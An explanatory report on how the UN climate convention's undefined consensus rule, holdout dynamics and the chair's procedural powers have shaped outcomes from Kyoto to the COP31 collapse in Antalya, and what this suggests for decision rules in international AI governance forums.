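# What the UN climate talks' consensus rule implies for decision-making in international AI governance

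## The climate convention's missing voting rule and the forums where AI is negotiated

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the treaty under which almost every government negotiates about global warming. Governments signed it at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. It has 198 parties, made up of 197 states and the European Union (Petri and Karlas, *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, 2025). The United States has given notice that it will leave on 27 February 2027 (United Nations depositary notice, *United States of America*, 2026).

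The parties meet every year as the Conference of the Parties (COP), the convention's supreme body. COP1 took place in Berlin in 1995 and COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. A president chairs each COP and declares whether it has adopted a text.

The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on a voting rule for most of their decisions, so for three decades those decisions have needed consensus, a term the convention uses but does not define. This requirement was criticised again after COP31, where the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the presidency's main text, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. Some critics wanted to drop the requirement altogether. The reforms that the UN's climate secretariat announced on 3 December do not do this, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

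Governments negotiating about artificial intelligence face the same choice of rule. Whether they are signing declarations, setting up UN bodies or discussing treaties, they have to decide what happens when a state objects. The climate talks have long tested one option, consensus, with nearly every state taking part.

### Consensus, unanimity and the last-resort vote

Suppose ten states are considering a motion that would require each to report serious AI accidents to the others within thirty days. Seven want it, two dislike it but not enough to object, and the tenth, State J, objects.

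Under unanimity, a motion passes only when every party positively agrees. This motion fails, and would fail even if J changed its mind and agreed, because two other states have not said yes.

Consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote if no party formally objects. The chair asks for objections, J raises its nameplate, and the motion fails again. This time the two lukewarm states do not affect the result, because they are standing aside, meaning they dislike the text but do not object to it. If the other states persuade J to stand aside too, the chair declares the motion adopted, with seven of the ten states actually supporting it. J is a holdout, a party whose refusal blocks a text or forces the others to weaken it, so the other nine have good reason to ask what J would accept.

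Parties may hold a last-resort vote once efforts to reach consensus have failed, usually with a threshold of two-thirds or more. In such a vote, J's objection counts as one vote. If the two lukewarm states also vote against the motion, it has seven votes out of ten, or 70 per cent, which is enough under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule. If they abstain, the result depends on how the rule treats abstentions. The climate convention's own voting clauses count only the parties that vote yes or no, so the motion would have seven votes out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, and pass under either rule. A three-quarters rule still lets three determined states out of ten block a text, but not one state alone.

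Most UN bodies combine the second and third of these methods. Under their rules, parties must seek consensus but can decide by a specified majority if they fail, as Depledge describes in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (2024). Parties to the climate convention also seek consensus, but they have no such fallback. Their working definition of consensus, that nobody has stated an objection, comes from custom and a 2017 handbook for presiding officers. Presidents follow the custom when they bring down the gavel and say, "I hear no objections, it is so decided".

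That understanding is weaker than a legal definition would be. Kemp's *Framework for the Future* (2014) found only two international instruments that define consensus: the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the World Trade Organization's rules on settling disputes. Without a definition, parties can dispute whether a single objection is a veto, and COP presidents have sometimes declared a text adopted despite an objection.

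### How the climate convention came to have no voting rule

The convention left most decision-making rules for later. Article 7, in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, required the COP to adopt its rules of procedure at its first session and allowed these to include "specified majorities" for particular decisions. It also required the COP to adopt the rules by consensus, so any party that feared being outvoted could object to a majority-voting rule.

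This should have been routine. The secretariat drew on precedents including the rules of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Negotiators had worked under the same provision while writing the climate convention and never used it.

Before COP1, members of the oil producers' cartel OPEC began to argue that there should be no last-resort vote on matters of substance. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led, and Nigeria, Iran and others joined them. Depledge recounts how US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised these delegations, passing them notes during plenary meetings. The practice became so blatant that the chair, the Argentine diplomat Raul Estrada Oyuela, banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. Germany and the Alliance of Small Island States had already tabled draft protocols with binding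 emission targets for developed countries, and a consensus requirement would let the oil exporters block any such protocol.

Donor countries, particularly the United States and France, also wanted a veto. They insisted on consensus for financial decisions because developing countries could easily outvote them. A compromise had begun to emerge, a double majority requiring separate majorities among donors and recipients, but the United States and some EU countries blocked it. OPEC then proposed a three-quarters majority vote for all decisions, including financial ones. Developing countries liked the idea but donors could not accept it, which is why it has since been described as a tactical move.

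Both positions appear in the draft the secretariat circulated before COP2, UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996). It prints rule 42 in square brackets, the UN's mark for wording that the parties have not agreed, and offers two alternatives. Alternative A allows a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, so oil exporters could be outvoted on emissions, but a bracketed exception would keep key funding decisions under consensus. Alternative B requires consensus on matters of substance, except for financial decisions, which would go to a two-thirds vote that donors could lose.

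COP1 avoided the problem by applying the draft rules without adopting them and leaving out rule 42, and later COPs have done the same. Parties agreed to do so again at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 November 2025* (2025). The Brazilian presidency then suggested making the arrangement automatic and setting the subject aside until a party wanted to reopen it. Parties did not reach consensus even on that, according to the Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025).

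The item returned to the agenda in Antalya, but the dispute had changed little. Tuvalu asked to discuss the voting options. The Arab Group answered that consensus was the only way forward, according to a Bulletin report that Goodfellow quotes in *The COP we need* (2026).

### What the parties can still vote on

The parties can still vote on some matters despite the missing rule, because the convention itself contains some voting provisions. Under Article 15, they may adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority of those present and voting once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, the two later climate treaties, apply the same rule to their own amendments.

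An amendment adopted by such a vote enters into force only after three-quarters of the parties, 149 of the present 198, have formally accepted it, and it binds only those that have accepted it. A new annex is adopted by the same majority vote, but after six months it binds every party that has not declined it in writing by then. The convention restricts annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material, so this easier route is of little use for creating new obligations.

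Under Article 17, the COP may adopt protocols, but the article does not specify the majority required, which rule 42 would have done. This is the important omission because a new protocol is an obvious way to make stronger commitments.

Some procedural votes are also available, because they appear in draft rules that the parties do apply:

- A delegate may appeal against the president's ruling on a point of order, and a simple majority can overturn the ruling.
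- Reopening a proposal that the same session has already adopted or rejected takes a two-thirds majority.
- The parties may vote to elect the COP's officers.
- Motions to adjourn a meeting or close a debate also go to a vote. The general majority for procedural decisions, however, is in rule 42, which the parties do not apply.

Delegates hardly ever use these powers. Depledge knows of very few votes on a chair's ruling, all by show of hands and none in a COP. The best-known took place in June 2013, in the subsidiary body for implementation, during a long fight over its agenda. So many delegations abstained that she suspects many did not know what to do. Threatening a procedural vote has been more useful than holding one, and has usually made the resisting parties back down. In May 2012, for instance, a South African ambassador threatened to call one in a dispute over who should chair the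 negotiations that later produced the Paris Agreement, and the parties settled on co-chairs instead.

The one exception came at COP1, when the parties had to choose a city for the permanent secretariat. Voting was then the most sensitive subject at the conference, and they called the process an "informal confidential survey". Three rounds of secret balloting eliminated Montevideo, Toronto and Geneva in turn, leaving Bonn. The parties have not repeated the exercise.

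### Where states negotiate on AI

AI has no counterpart to the COP. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes how, up to the middle of 2025, existing organisations added AI to their agendas and governments created new forums for AI alone. Companies and civil society groups take part in many of these bodies, but Natorski argues that states remain the decisive actors, setting the agenda, negotiating the commitments and carrying them out. Those commitments are mostly soft law, which has political weight but no legal force.

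Natorski also notes the paradox that the number of forums keeps growing while only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant ones. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had reached much the same conclusion in 2024, when it found hundreds of guides and sets of principles but no representative global framework to coordinate them.

The main forums differ a great deal in what a single refusal can do.

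| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Does the output bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley Park in 2023, then Seoul, Paris and New Delhi) and the REAIM summits on military AI | States that the host invites, along with companies and other groups | Each state chooses whether to sign the final declaration | No. A signature is a political commitment |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN member states | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions. Members often adopt texts without a vote, as they did with a resolution on AI in March 2024 | No. Its resolutions on AI are recommendations |
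| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, both created by the General Assembly in 2025 | Dialogue: all UN members, with other groups. Panel: 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | The dialogue is mainly for discussion, which its co-chairs summarise. The panel writes reports | No |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the home of UN talks on autonomous weapons | The roughly 130 states that have joined the convention | Consensus | A new protocol would bind the states that consented to it. Reports of its expert group bind nobody |
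| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open to the Council's 46 members, the EU and certain other states | The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in 2024. Each state decides for itself whether to join | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force |
| Small groups, such as the G7 and the OECD | G7: seven states and the EU. OECD: 38 states | Agreement among the members | Usually not. The OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI is voluntary |

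The conventional weapons convention most closely resembles the climate talks, because its membership is wide and one objection can stop a text. Its talks on autonomous weapons failed in Geneva in November 2026, the same month the climate talks collapsed in Antalya.

Elsewhere, an objector has less power. A state that dislikes a General Assembly resolution may be outvoted, although sponsors who want every member's support will often soften the text first. A state that dislikes the Council of Europe's convention can stay out without preventing others from joining. Small groups give each member a say over the common text, but they give none to the states outside. The climate experience is still relevant to AI, but its lesson depends on the forum, and three questions need separate answers.

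AI summits produce declarations that politically bind only the states that choose to sign them, so no government can veto one. The host has to decide how much to concede for a reluctant power's signature.

An AI treaty might also create a standing body to take later decisions under it. The treaty's founders would need to settle what that body may put to a vote, and by what majority, preferably before the first serious dispute.

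The remaining question is when a few states should act without waiting for the rest. A minilateral coalition, meaning a small group of states, can act without the consent of holdouts. But it leaves out governments whose cooperation it may later need and whose people the technology will affect anyway.

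## How one objector blocks or weakens a text

### The holdout and the default outcome

In the accident-reporting example, State J could only accept or refuse the motion. Negotiators can usually rewrite a text as well, so a holdout affects what the others propose as well as whether they succeed. How much it can win in concessions depends on the default outcome, meaning what remains in force if the states adopt nothing new.

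Suppose five states are negotiating a rule on reporting AI accidents. They rate possible texts by ambition, from 0 (no duty to report anything) to 10 (immediate public reporting of every accident). Their preferred levels are 1, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and each state accepts any text at least as close to its preferred level as the default outcome.

If no reporting rule exists yet, states that fail to agree are left with the default of 0. The least ambitious state prefers 1, so it accepts any text up to 2, which is as far from its preference as the default is. By the same reasoning, the state that prefers 4 accepts anything up to 8, and the other three accept anything on the scale. These ranges change if an earlier agreement already puts the default at 3.

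| Preferred level | Texts the state accepts if the default is 0 | Texts the state accepts if the default is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 3 to 5 |
| 6 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 9 |
| 8 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 10 |
| 9 | 0 to 10 | 3 to 10 |

In the first case, the default is 0 and the state preferring 8 proposes a text at 8. The least ambitious state objects. The others can give up, which leaves them at 0, or weaken the text until the objection goes away, which gets them to 2. All four prefer 2 to 0, so they weaken the text. The holdout can get this result without being powerful or persuading anyone, as long as it minds failure less than the others do.

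Under a four-fifths vote, the proposers lose one vote to the same objection and can pass the text with the other four. The limit rises to 8, the most that the state preferring 4 will accept. That state would push for something nearer to 4, so the states may agree on less than 8, but they have four times as much room to bargain.

If the default level of regulation is 3, no new text can pass by consensus. The least ambitious state already has more regulation than it wanted, so it refuses anything above 3, while the other four refuse anything below 3. A four-fifths vote could still raise the level to 5.

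Reaching an agreement can also leave states stuck. If the five start at 0 and adopt a text at 2 by consensus, 2 becomes the new default. The least ambitious state will then refuse any increase, and the other four will refuse any reduction. A first agreement can therefore be easier to reach than a second. Ambitious states have a veto too, which they can use to defend what they have already won.

A single scale leaves out bargaining across subjects and bluffing by states. Real texts cover several subjects at once, and a state that dislikes a reporting duty may accept it in return for money or technical help. The least ambitious state also gains by insisting that it cannot go beyond 1 when it would accept 2, because no other state can see its real limit.

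### The odds with seven parties and with 198

Consensus becomes harder as the number of parties grows, even when no party is especially stubborn. If each party independently accepts a given text with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them accept is 0.99⁷, or about 93 per cent, for seven parties. For the climate convention's 198 parties, it is 0.99¹⁹⁸, or about 14 per cent. To match the group of seven, each of the 198 would have to accept with a probability of about 0.9996.

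The climate talks adopt far more texts than this calculation implies, partly because governments do not decide independently. Most negotiate in blocs, such as the African Group or the Alliance of Small Island States, and take many positions together. If the 198 parties acted as 15 blocs, each accepting with the same probability of 0.99, the chance of agreement would be 86 per cent.

A president can also win over a reluctant party with a concession in another text, although other parties may then hold out for concessions too. Fear of isolation also discourages objections. As more parties accept a text, the remaining objectors face more pressure, and a small delegation left alone at the end of an all-night session may decide that continuing to object is not worth the trouble.

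These influences can also work against agreement. A bloc that promises to stand by its most reluctant member makes that member harder to persuade. Once a large party has objected, smaller ones can join it with few consequences, which may be part of what happened in Antalya.

### The Antalya pact

COP31 was due to run from 9 to 20 November 2026 but ended on the 22nd, making it the longest COP yet. Turkey's environment minister, Murat Kurum, was its president, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. They wanted the parties to adopt a cover decision, a broad political statement issued alongside a COP's more specific decisions.

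The talks did not have to produce a cover decision. Catherine Abreu, who directs the International Climate Politics Hub, points out in Carbon Brief's *Is there a precedent for events at COP31?* (2026) that most COPs have ended without one and that they became regular practice only from 2021. If this one failed, no existing commitment would lapse.

The main dispute was over fossil fuels. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, the parties had called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels", the first such call in a cover decision. Many governments wanted the Antalya pact to repeat that call. Some also wanted it to mention a roadmap for the transition, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had launched as president of COP30.

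The presidency's first draft, published on 16 November, had 144 paragraphs and strong wording on fossil fuels. It compiled what different parties had asked for. According to Carbon Brief's *First draft cover decision lands at COP31* (2026), it came with a note that it was "not intended to reflect consensus". Goodfellow reports that Russia and the Arab Group had rejected it by the next day.

On 19 November the presidency published a second draft, with 80 paragraphs. Carbon Brief's *Second draft 'cover decision' at COP31* (2026) compares it with the first draft and shows how much was cut.

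| Subject | Draft of 16 November | Draft of 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | Called for accelerated action to phase them out | No mention |
| Finance for adapting to climate change | A goal of $120 billion | No figure |
| Unilateral trade measures | "Serious concerns", and a call for developed countries to phase the measures out by 2027 | "Notes the concerns", with no call to phase them out |
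| Reform of the climate talks | A summary of views for discussion at COP32 | A summary report for COP34, two years later |

A holdout can thus weaken a draft before the plenary begins. A presidency that expects a veto removes the offending passage itself, so the party that would have objected does not have to do so in public. It is hard to prove that this explains any particular cut, since some ideas in the first draft never had a chance of agreement. But oil exporters had reason to welcome the omission of fossil fuels, and donors the removal of the $120 billion. The softer trade language suited the EU, whose carbon border levy is one of the measures that developing countries complain about. The cuts took something from almost everyone and left few delegations with much in the text to defend.

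The remaining language on energy was vague. The second draft, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), recognised the role of "the energy transition" in energy security but did not name the fuels that countries were to move away from.

On 20 November, ministers and envoys from 23 countries, including Germany, France, the UK, Brazil, Indonesia and Panama, held a press conference to demand that the presidency restore the fossil fuel wording (Carbon Brief, *23 countries call for COP31 cover text*, 2026). The draft dated 2 am on 22 November still had no explicit reference to a transition away from fossil fuels, and it left open how much money would go to adaptation. It did set a goal of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35 per cent by 2035, and it backed carbon capture on a gigatonne scale (Das, *Cover decision retains 35% electrification target*, 2026).

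The EU asked for the floor that afternoon, just after Kurum began introducing the pact. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, spoke for the bloc and rejected a decision "that does not even mention fossil fuels", as *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (The Local, 2026) quotes him. The Marshall Islands' envoy, Kathy Jetnil-Kijiner, said her country would not accept an outcome that threatened its future. A vice-president from Azerbaijan, who had taken over the chair, eventually confirmed that there was no consensus.

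### A veto against retreat

A party that blocks a text may want a stronger one, though people usually picture a holdout as the party that wants least. In Antalya, oil exporters had kept fossil fuels out of the pact by threatening a veto, but the parties that finally stopped the pact wanted it to go further. Farhana Yamin, a climate lawyer who has advised the Marshall Islands, told Carbon Brief that this was the first time higher-ambition states had actively rejected the lowest common denominator on offer.

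The five-state example partly explains this. The Dubai call had raised the default above zero, and ambitious states will refuse any text they consider worse than the default. Abreu took this view, arguing that rejection was the only way to protect goals the parties had already agreed.

But the pact would not have repealed the Dubai call. Arguably, omitting the call left it unchanged and the electrification goal was a small gain, so the EU should have accepted the text. Its refusal makes sense only if the omission itself counted as a retreat, or if the EU cared about something other than the wording, such as its reputation at home or its bargaining position at the next COP.

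Some evidence suggests that leaving fossil fuels out of a text had come to look like a retreat. The COP30 text had also left them out, and the parties had adopted it unhappily. Colombia was among the countries that bitterly objected, according to Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge*, but the EU let the text pass. A second omission in two years, next to a prominent role for carbon capture, was harder to treat as a drafting accident. The EU's decision to speak first this time also mattered, because Vanuatu or Belize would have taken a greater risk by objecting alone.

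Delegations also cared about their reputations. Jen Iris Allan, who watched the closing plenary, argues in The COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026) that everyone arrived knowing the pact would fail, and that delegations had come to influence who got the blame. If she is right, the plenary speeches are weak evidence of what each party would have accepted in private a day earlier.

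### How many objected, and who was to blame

Press reports gave the impression that about 130 countries had blocked the pact. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) likewise states that more than 130 parties refused to adopt it. The figure appears to come from a letter, backed by around 130 countries, requesting that the outcome reflect the Dubai commitment. Backing such a request is much easier than objecting to a text in plenary.

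According to The COP Observatory, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary of the session lists fewer objectors: the EU, Panama, Vanuatu, Belize, the Marshall Islands, Norway and a few others. The UK and the Environmental Integrity Group, a bloc of six countries that includes Switzerland and Mexico, warned against retreating from earlier agreements. allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) lists the UK among those that rejected the pact outright.

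Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, count more than 100 developing countries in the blocs that did not support a reference to the roadmap. Together with the 130 on the other side, that exceeds the 198 parties, so some governments must appear in both totals. This can easily happen when a country signs a letter and its bloc then takes a different position, or when the letter and the later demand differ slightly.

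These numbers made no difference under consensus, but they would have mattered a great deal in a vote. The convention gives each state one vote and lets the EU cast its 27 members' votes, so there are 197 votes in all, and a three-quarters majority needs 148 if everyone votes. The objectors named above had 32 votes, or 39 with the UK and the whole Environmental Integrity Group. If every other state had voted in favour, the pact would have passed with 158 votes, or 80 per cent. If all 130 backers of the letter had voted against the pact, it would have fallen short of even a simple majority.

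Nobody knows how those states would have voted, and a presidency that could call a vote might have written a different pact. Still, the floor record suggests that a last-resort vote in Antalya could have helped the oil exporters, and that Panama, which wants majority voting, might have lost it.

People disagree about who was to blame because they disagree about which red line was unreasonable. European Parliament Research, part of an EU institution, blames Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia. In its account, they refused any wording on fossil fuels and would not accept even the electrification goal if it referred to clean energy. The EU and its allies then refused to accept what was left.

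Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, give the opposite account. They describe many developing countries as willing to adopt the pact despite its faults, and accuse the EU of threatening to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. In their account, several blocs had told the presidency that they could not join a consensus on a text containing voluntary initiatives such as the roadmap. One negotiator suggested that the presidency put such initiatives in its own declaration instead. This account relies heavily on unnamed sources who were parties to the dispute.

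The accounts differ in tone but agree that one side would not accept the fossil fuel wording and the other would not accept a pact without it. No text satisfied both, and each side saw the other as the holdout.

Both cases were also partly about money. According to The COP Observatory, the African Group's position was that it could support the texts while objecting to parts of them, which in practice means standing aside. It objected that the pact promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035 without a clear baseline or sum. Meena Raman of the Third World Network told Carbon Brief that it was hypocritical for the EU to demand a transition away from fossil fuels when its climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, had said before the summit that finance was "dead in the water". Poorer countries may well accept more ambitious climate action if others help pay for it. Offering finance is therefore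 one of the few ways to widen the range of texts that everyone accepts, but little was offered in Antalya.

Parties decide each agenda item separately, and despite the objections they adopted decisions on the new just transition mechanism, loss and damage, adaptation, and several finance and technology items, though many of these were weak. Joanna Depledge, whose work on the voting rule appears above, told Carbon Brief that COP31 was "not a failure as such", because the cover decision was an add-on. She contrasted it with The Hague in 2000 and Copenhagen in 2009, where parties failed to complete their main task.

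Around 80 countries signed up to the 35 per cent electrification goal as a voluntary pledge outside the negotiations, where no objector could block it, according to Carbon Brief's *Key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Antalya* (2026).

### Blocking an agenda or deferring a decision

A party can use its veto long before there is a text. Parties open each session by adopting an agenda, also by consensus. Any party can block the agenda because it omits an item the party wants or includes one it dislikes. The chair may suggest starting work on a provisional agenda, but this also works only if no party objects.

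The worst case came in Bonn in June 2013, when Russia, Belarus and Ukraine asked the subsidiary body for implementation, which prepares many of the COP's decisions, to add an agenda item on how the parties take decisions. They were still angry that the president of COP18 had overruled their objections in Doha six months earlier. Other countries refused to add the item, and a rare show of hands on the chair's ruling did not settle the matter. The two-week session ended without an agreed agenda, so the body did none of its substantive work.

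The three countries lost that dispute but got much of what they wanted. Decision-making became an item on the COP's own agenda that November and was still on it thirteen years later in Antalya.

Agenda disputes remain a risk because parties keep proposing additions. They proposed eight before COP30, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). COP31 opened with more than 100 agenda items.

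An objector can also block a text less openly, by delaying it. Under draft rule 16, any item that a session does not finish goes automatically onto the agenda of the next one. The parties apply this rule but not draft rule 42, so they have an agreed procedure for postponing a decision but none for taking one over an objection. A party that prefers the status quo can keep talking until time runs out and preserve it for another year, without having to defend a veto in public.

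In Bonn in June 2026, for example, parties disagreed over the global goal on adaptation, including how to treat finance. After some objected to proposed changes to the text, the presiding officer announced that there was "no way forward" and invoked rule 16, according to the Third World Network. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) found that on many other items the parties could not agree to send a document to Antalya recording their work. Without such a document, a deferral sets the talks back further, because negotiators at the next session may have to start again without a shared text.

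The parties at Antalya also deferred items that they could not settle by consensus. Chatterjee and Kung report that rule 16 carried forward the programme on cutting emissions, guidance on what national climate pledges should contain, and the old item on decision-making, which again left the consensus rule itself unresolved.

Some postponements happen because a large meeting runs out of time, not because a party is holding out. By the fourth day of COP31, the parties had postponed or deferred 11 items and had no draft text on another 48, which Carbon Brief's *COP31 draft text update 12 November* (2026) called "pretty normal". From outside, a deliberate delay looks much the same as one caused by an overcrowded timetable, which makes holdouts difficult to study.

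### Kyoto and Paris under the same rule

The obvious objection is that the climate talks have produced major agreements without a voting rule. The parties, including the oil exporters, adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015 by consensus. If one reluctant state could hold all the others to its own level of ambition, neither treaty should have been possible.

Part of the answer is the default outcome, meaning what happens if the parties don't agree. Before Kyoto, no country had a binding emissions target. Before Paris, the existing targets and pledges ran only to 2020. In both cases, failure would have left the parties close to zero on the five-state scale, where the range of texts that everyone prefers to failure is widest.

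The treaties also imposed few obligations on the states most likely to refuse them. Kyoto set emission targets only for industrialised countries, since COP1 had ruled out new commitments for developing ones. Most parties could therefore accept it without taking on a target. Oil exporters, who feared losing sales, obtained clauses on limiting the harm climate policies might do to economies like theirs.

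The Paris Agreement went further and let every party write its own target. Each party must prepare a national contribution and update it every five years, but it has no legal duty to achieve its target. A state that wants to do little can pledge little, even if others pledge much more. This removes most of that state's reason to veto the treaty, but also most of the treaty's power to make it do more.

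American negotiators could not accept one word in the last draft of the Paris Agreement, which stated that developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide emission targets. That would have created a new legal duty, and President Obama would have had to seek the Senate's approval, which he was unlikely to get. In the final hours the word was weakened to "should", and the secretariat presented the change as the correction of a technical error. Nearly everyone was relieved by the change.

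Kyoto and Paris therefore show that states can reach consensus when failure is unattractive or when a text lets them choose their own obligations. They cannot show how much stronger the treaties would have been under another rule. A vote might have achieved less than its supporters hope, because it lets the other states adopt a text over a holdout's objection but cannot make the holdout join. The United States joined the consensus in Kyoto but never ratified the protocol, and it could also have stayed out if it had been outvoted.

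The Dubai call of 2023 is a harder case for the model. The Paris Agreement was in force by then, so the default was well above zero, and Saudi Arabia could have objected to any mention of fossil fuels. The wording helps to explain why it didn't. The parties called on countries to "contribute to" a list of global efforts, which included carbon capture as well as the transition away from fossil fuels. A separate paragraph recognised a role for "transitional fuels", widely understood to mean gas. Each government could find something in the list that suited it, but three years later in Antalya they were still arguing about which parts they had agreed to act on.

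## Who decides that consensus exists

Observers of the climate talks disagree about whether a single country can block an agreement. An AFP report from Antalya, carried by The New Indian Express, said it can. According to The Global Observatory's *Chaos at COP*, an account of the Belém summit a year earlier, nearly everyone agrees that one party's opposition is not enough to block an agreement.

The convention does not define consensus, so the chair has to decide on the spot whether a raised nameplate or an angry speech amounts to an objection. Chairs at past COPs have ruled differently in similar situations.

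### The chair's tools

A chair's influence begins with private consultations. The climate secretariat's *Presiding Officers' Guide to the UNFCCC Process* (UNFCCC, 2025) describes several kinds. The chair can meet parties one at a time, call in the heads of delegation, or gather a few "friends of the chair" to work on the hardest issue. Friends-of-the-chair meetings are closed to observers and do not follow the draft rules of procedure. They cannot take decisions, but they help the chair learn which objections are firm and which a concession might remove.

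The chair also chooses whom to consult. In Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung, several developing-country groups heard nothing from the presidency for more than two days before the final texts came out. Some delegates began to suspect that the presidency was talking only to developed countries.

The chair also has some control over the draft. A chair may write a compromise text without asking permission, but has to withdraw it if any party objects to discussing it. A presidency can also decide that there should be a political text. *El fracaso de Antalya* (Tavera and Parra, 2026) describes how Turkey and Australia announced their cover decision in October and asked every negotiating group what it should contain. The groups asked for everything they wanted, and the text ended up with 98 paragraphs. Stela Herschmann, a Brazilian campaigner, told Tavera and Parra that nobody had requested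 a cover decision and that it took time away from the negotiating rooms. Pardikar (2026), in *Counterpoint*, also warns against presidencies putting cover decisions ahead of the negotiations.

A chair can then release the text so late that parties must accept or reject it as written, because they have no time to consult their capitals and anyone who proposes an amendment invites others to do the same. The last Antalya drafts appeared in the early hours of 22 November, and the plenary began that afternoon. Waiting is also risky for the chair, because two-thirds of the parties must be present to take a decision. Delegates were leaving by that afternoon, and Chatterjee and Kung report that fear of losing this quorum helped force the presidency to start the plenary.

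In the plenary, the chair manages the list of speakers. By custom, four groups with no members in common speak first: the G77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), the EU, the Umbrella Group of other developed countries, and the Environmental Integrity Group. Other blocs follow, and individual countries come last. A large bloc can therefore object at once, while a lone country may have to wait through a series of speeches in favour. The order also affects how outsiders understand a dispute. The EU's explanation of the Antalya failure was about fossil fuels, and the African Group's was about finance. Jen Iris Allan of The COP Observatory watched the EU's explanation reach the cameras outside while the African Group's was still "stuck at the microphone".

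The gavel is the president's most powerful tool. A president who wants a text adopted can bring the gavel down quickly, or put off a request to speak until afterwards. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Laurent Fabius did this in Paris in 2015, when Nicaragua asked for the floor and he gave it only after declaring the Paris Agreement adopted.

Finally, parties can place statements in the official report of the session. A government that disliked a decision can then show people at home that it said so. The chair can offer this option to persuade an objector to let the text through, but a statement made after the gavel cannot block the decision.

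### What the secretariat tells chairs about objections

The secretariat's guide follows the customary definition of consensus. It cites a 2002 opinion in which the UN's chief lawyer wrote that states need not favour every element of a text they adopt. Parties can criticise a decision or express reservations without blocking it, as long as none explicitly objects at the moment of adoption.

Delegates often leave unclear whether they are formally objecting. A chair who is unsure should stop and ask the party directly. If the party says no, the chair may ask it to save its statement until after the adoption, but should let it speak first if it insists. If it says yes, the chair cannot adopt the text by consensus. The chair can then ask the party to record a reservation instead of objecting, suspend the meeting for more talks, or postpone the item to a later session.

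On this reading, any party that confirms its objection has a veto, and presidents were wrong to overrule objectors at some of the best-known COPs. But the guide has no legal force, and the secretariat acknowledges that the parties have the final say in interpreting their rules.

The right to appeal against a chair's ruling gives a lone objector little protection. The secretariat counts only one vote on such an appeal, held in Bonn in June 2013, and the party that appealed was the only one to vote for it.

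A majority could even use an appeal to override a veto. Suppose a chair declares a text adopted, an objector appeals, and a bare majority upholds the chair. The majority would have adopted the text with fewer votes than the two-thirds that draft rule 42 would have required. No COP has done this, but the appeal rule does not clearly prevent it.

### Five disputed endings

Presidents have faced open objections at five COPs with very different results.

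| COP | Objectors | Their weight | Chair's ruling | Later consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen 2009 | About six, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela | Little economic or diplomatic power | Not adopted. The COP only "took note" of the text | Most countries endorsed the text anyway, and the parties adopted much of its content in Cancún |
| Cancún 2010 | Bolivia | Little | Adopted over the objection | Bolivia protested, but the decisions stood |
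| Doha 2012 | Russia, Belarus and Ukraine | Russia was a major power and one of the largest emitters | Adopted without letting Russia speak first | The decision stood, but the three blocked a Bonn session in 2013 |
| Belém 2025 | About six Latin American countries, not all of which wanted to block | Mostly middle-sized economies | Adopted, and confirmed after a suspension | An apology, a promise of better practice and further talks on the disputed texts |
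| Antalya 2026 | At least 32 states, counting the EU's 27 members | The EU is a major economy and donor | Not adopted | The pact fell, and the reforms announced in December kept the consensus requirement |

In Copenhagen, about 30 leaders and ministers, including those of the United States and China, wrote a political accord largely outside the formal talks and presented it to the other countries on the last night. Some objectors thought it too weak, and others resented having had no part in it. The Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, was presiding and did not declare it adopted. Rietig and colleagues cite research that attributes the summit's failure partly to his unfamiliarity with the rules. After hours of argument, a conference vice-president from the Bahamas gavelled through the decision to take note of the accord.

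Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, presided over the talks in Cancún a year later and consulted widely. Bolivia formally objected that the agreements did not go far enough. Espinosa answered that she had heard Bolivia's views, but that consensus did not give one country "the right of veto" over 193 others. She brought down the gavel to cheers. Bolivia called the ruling a betrayal of democratic principles.

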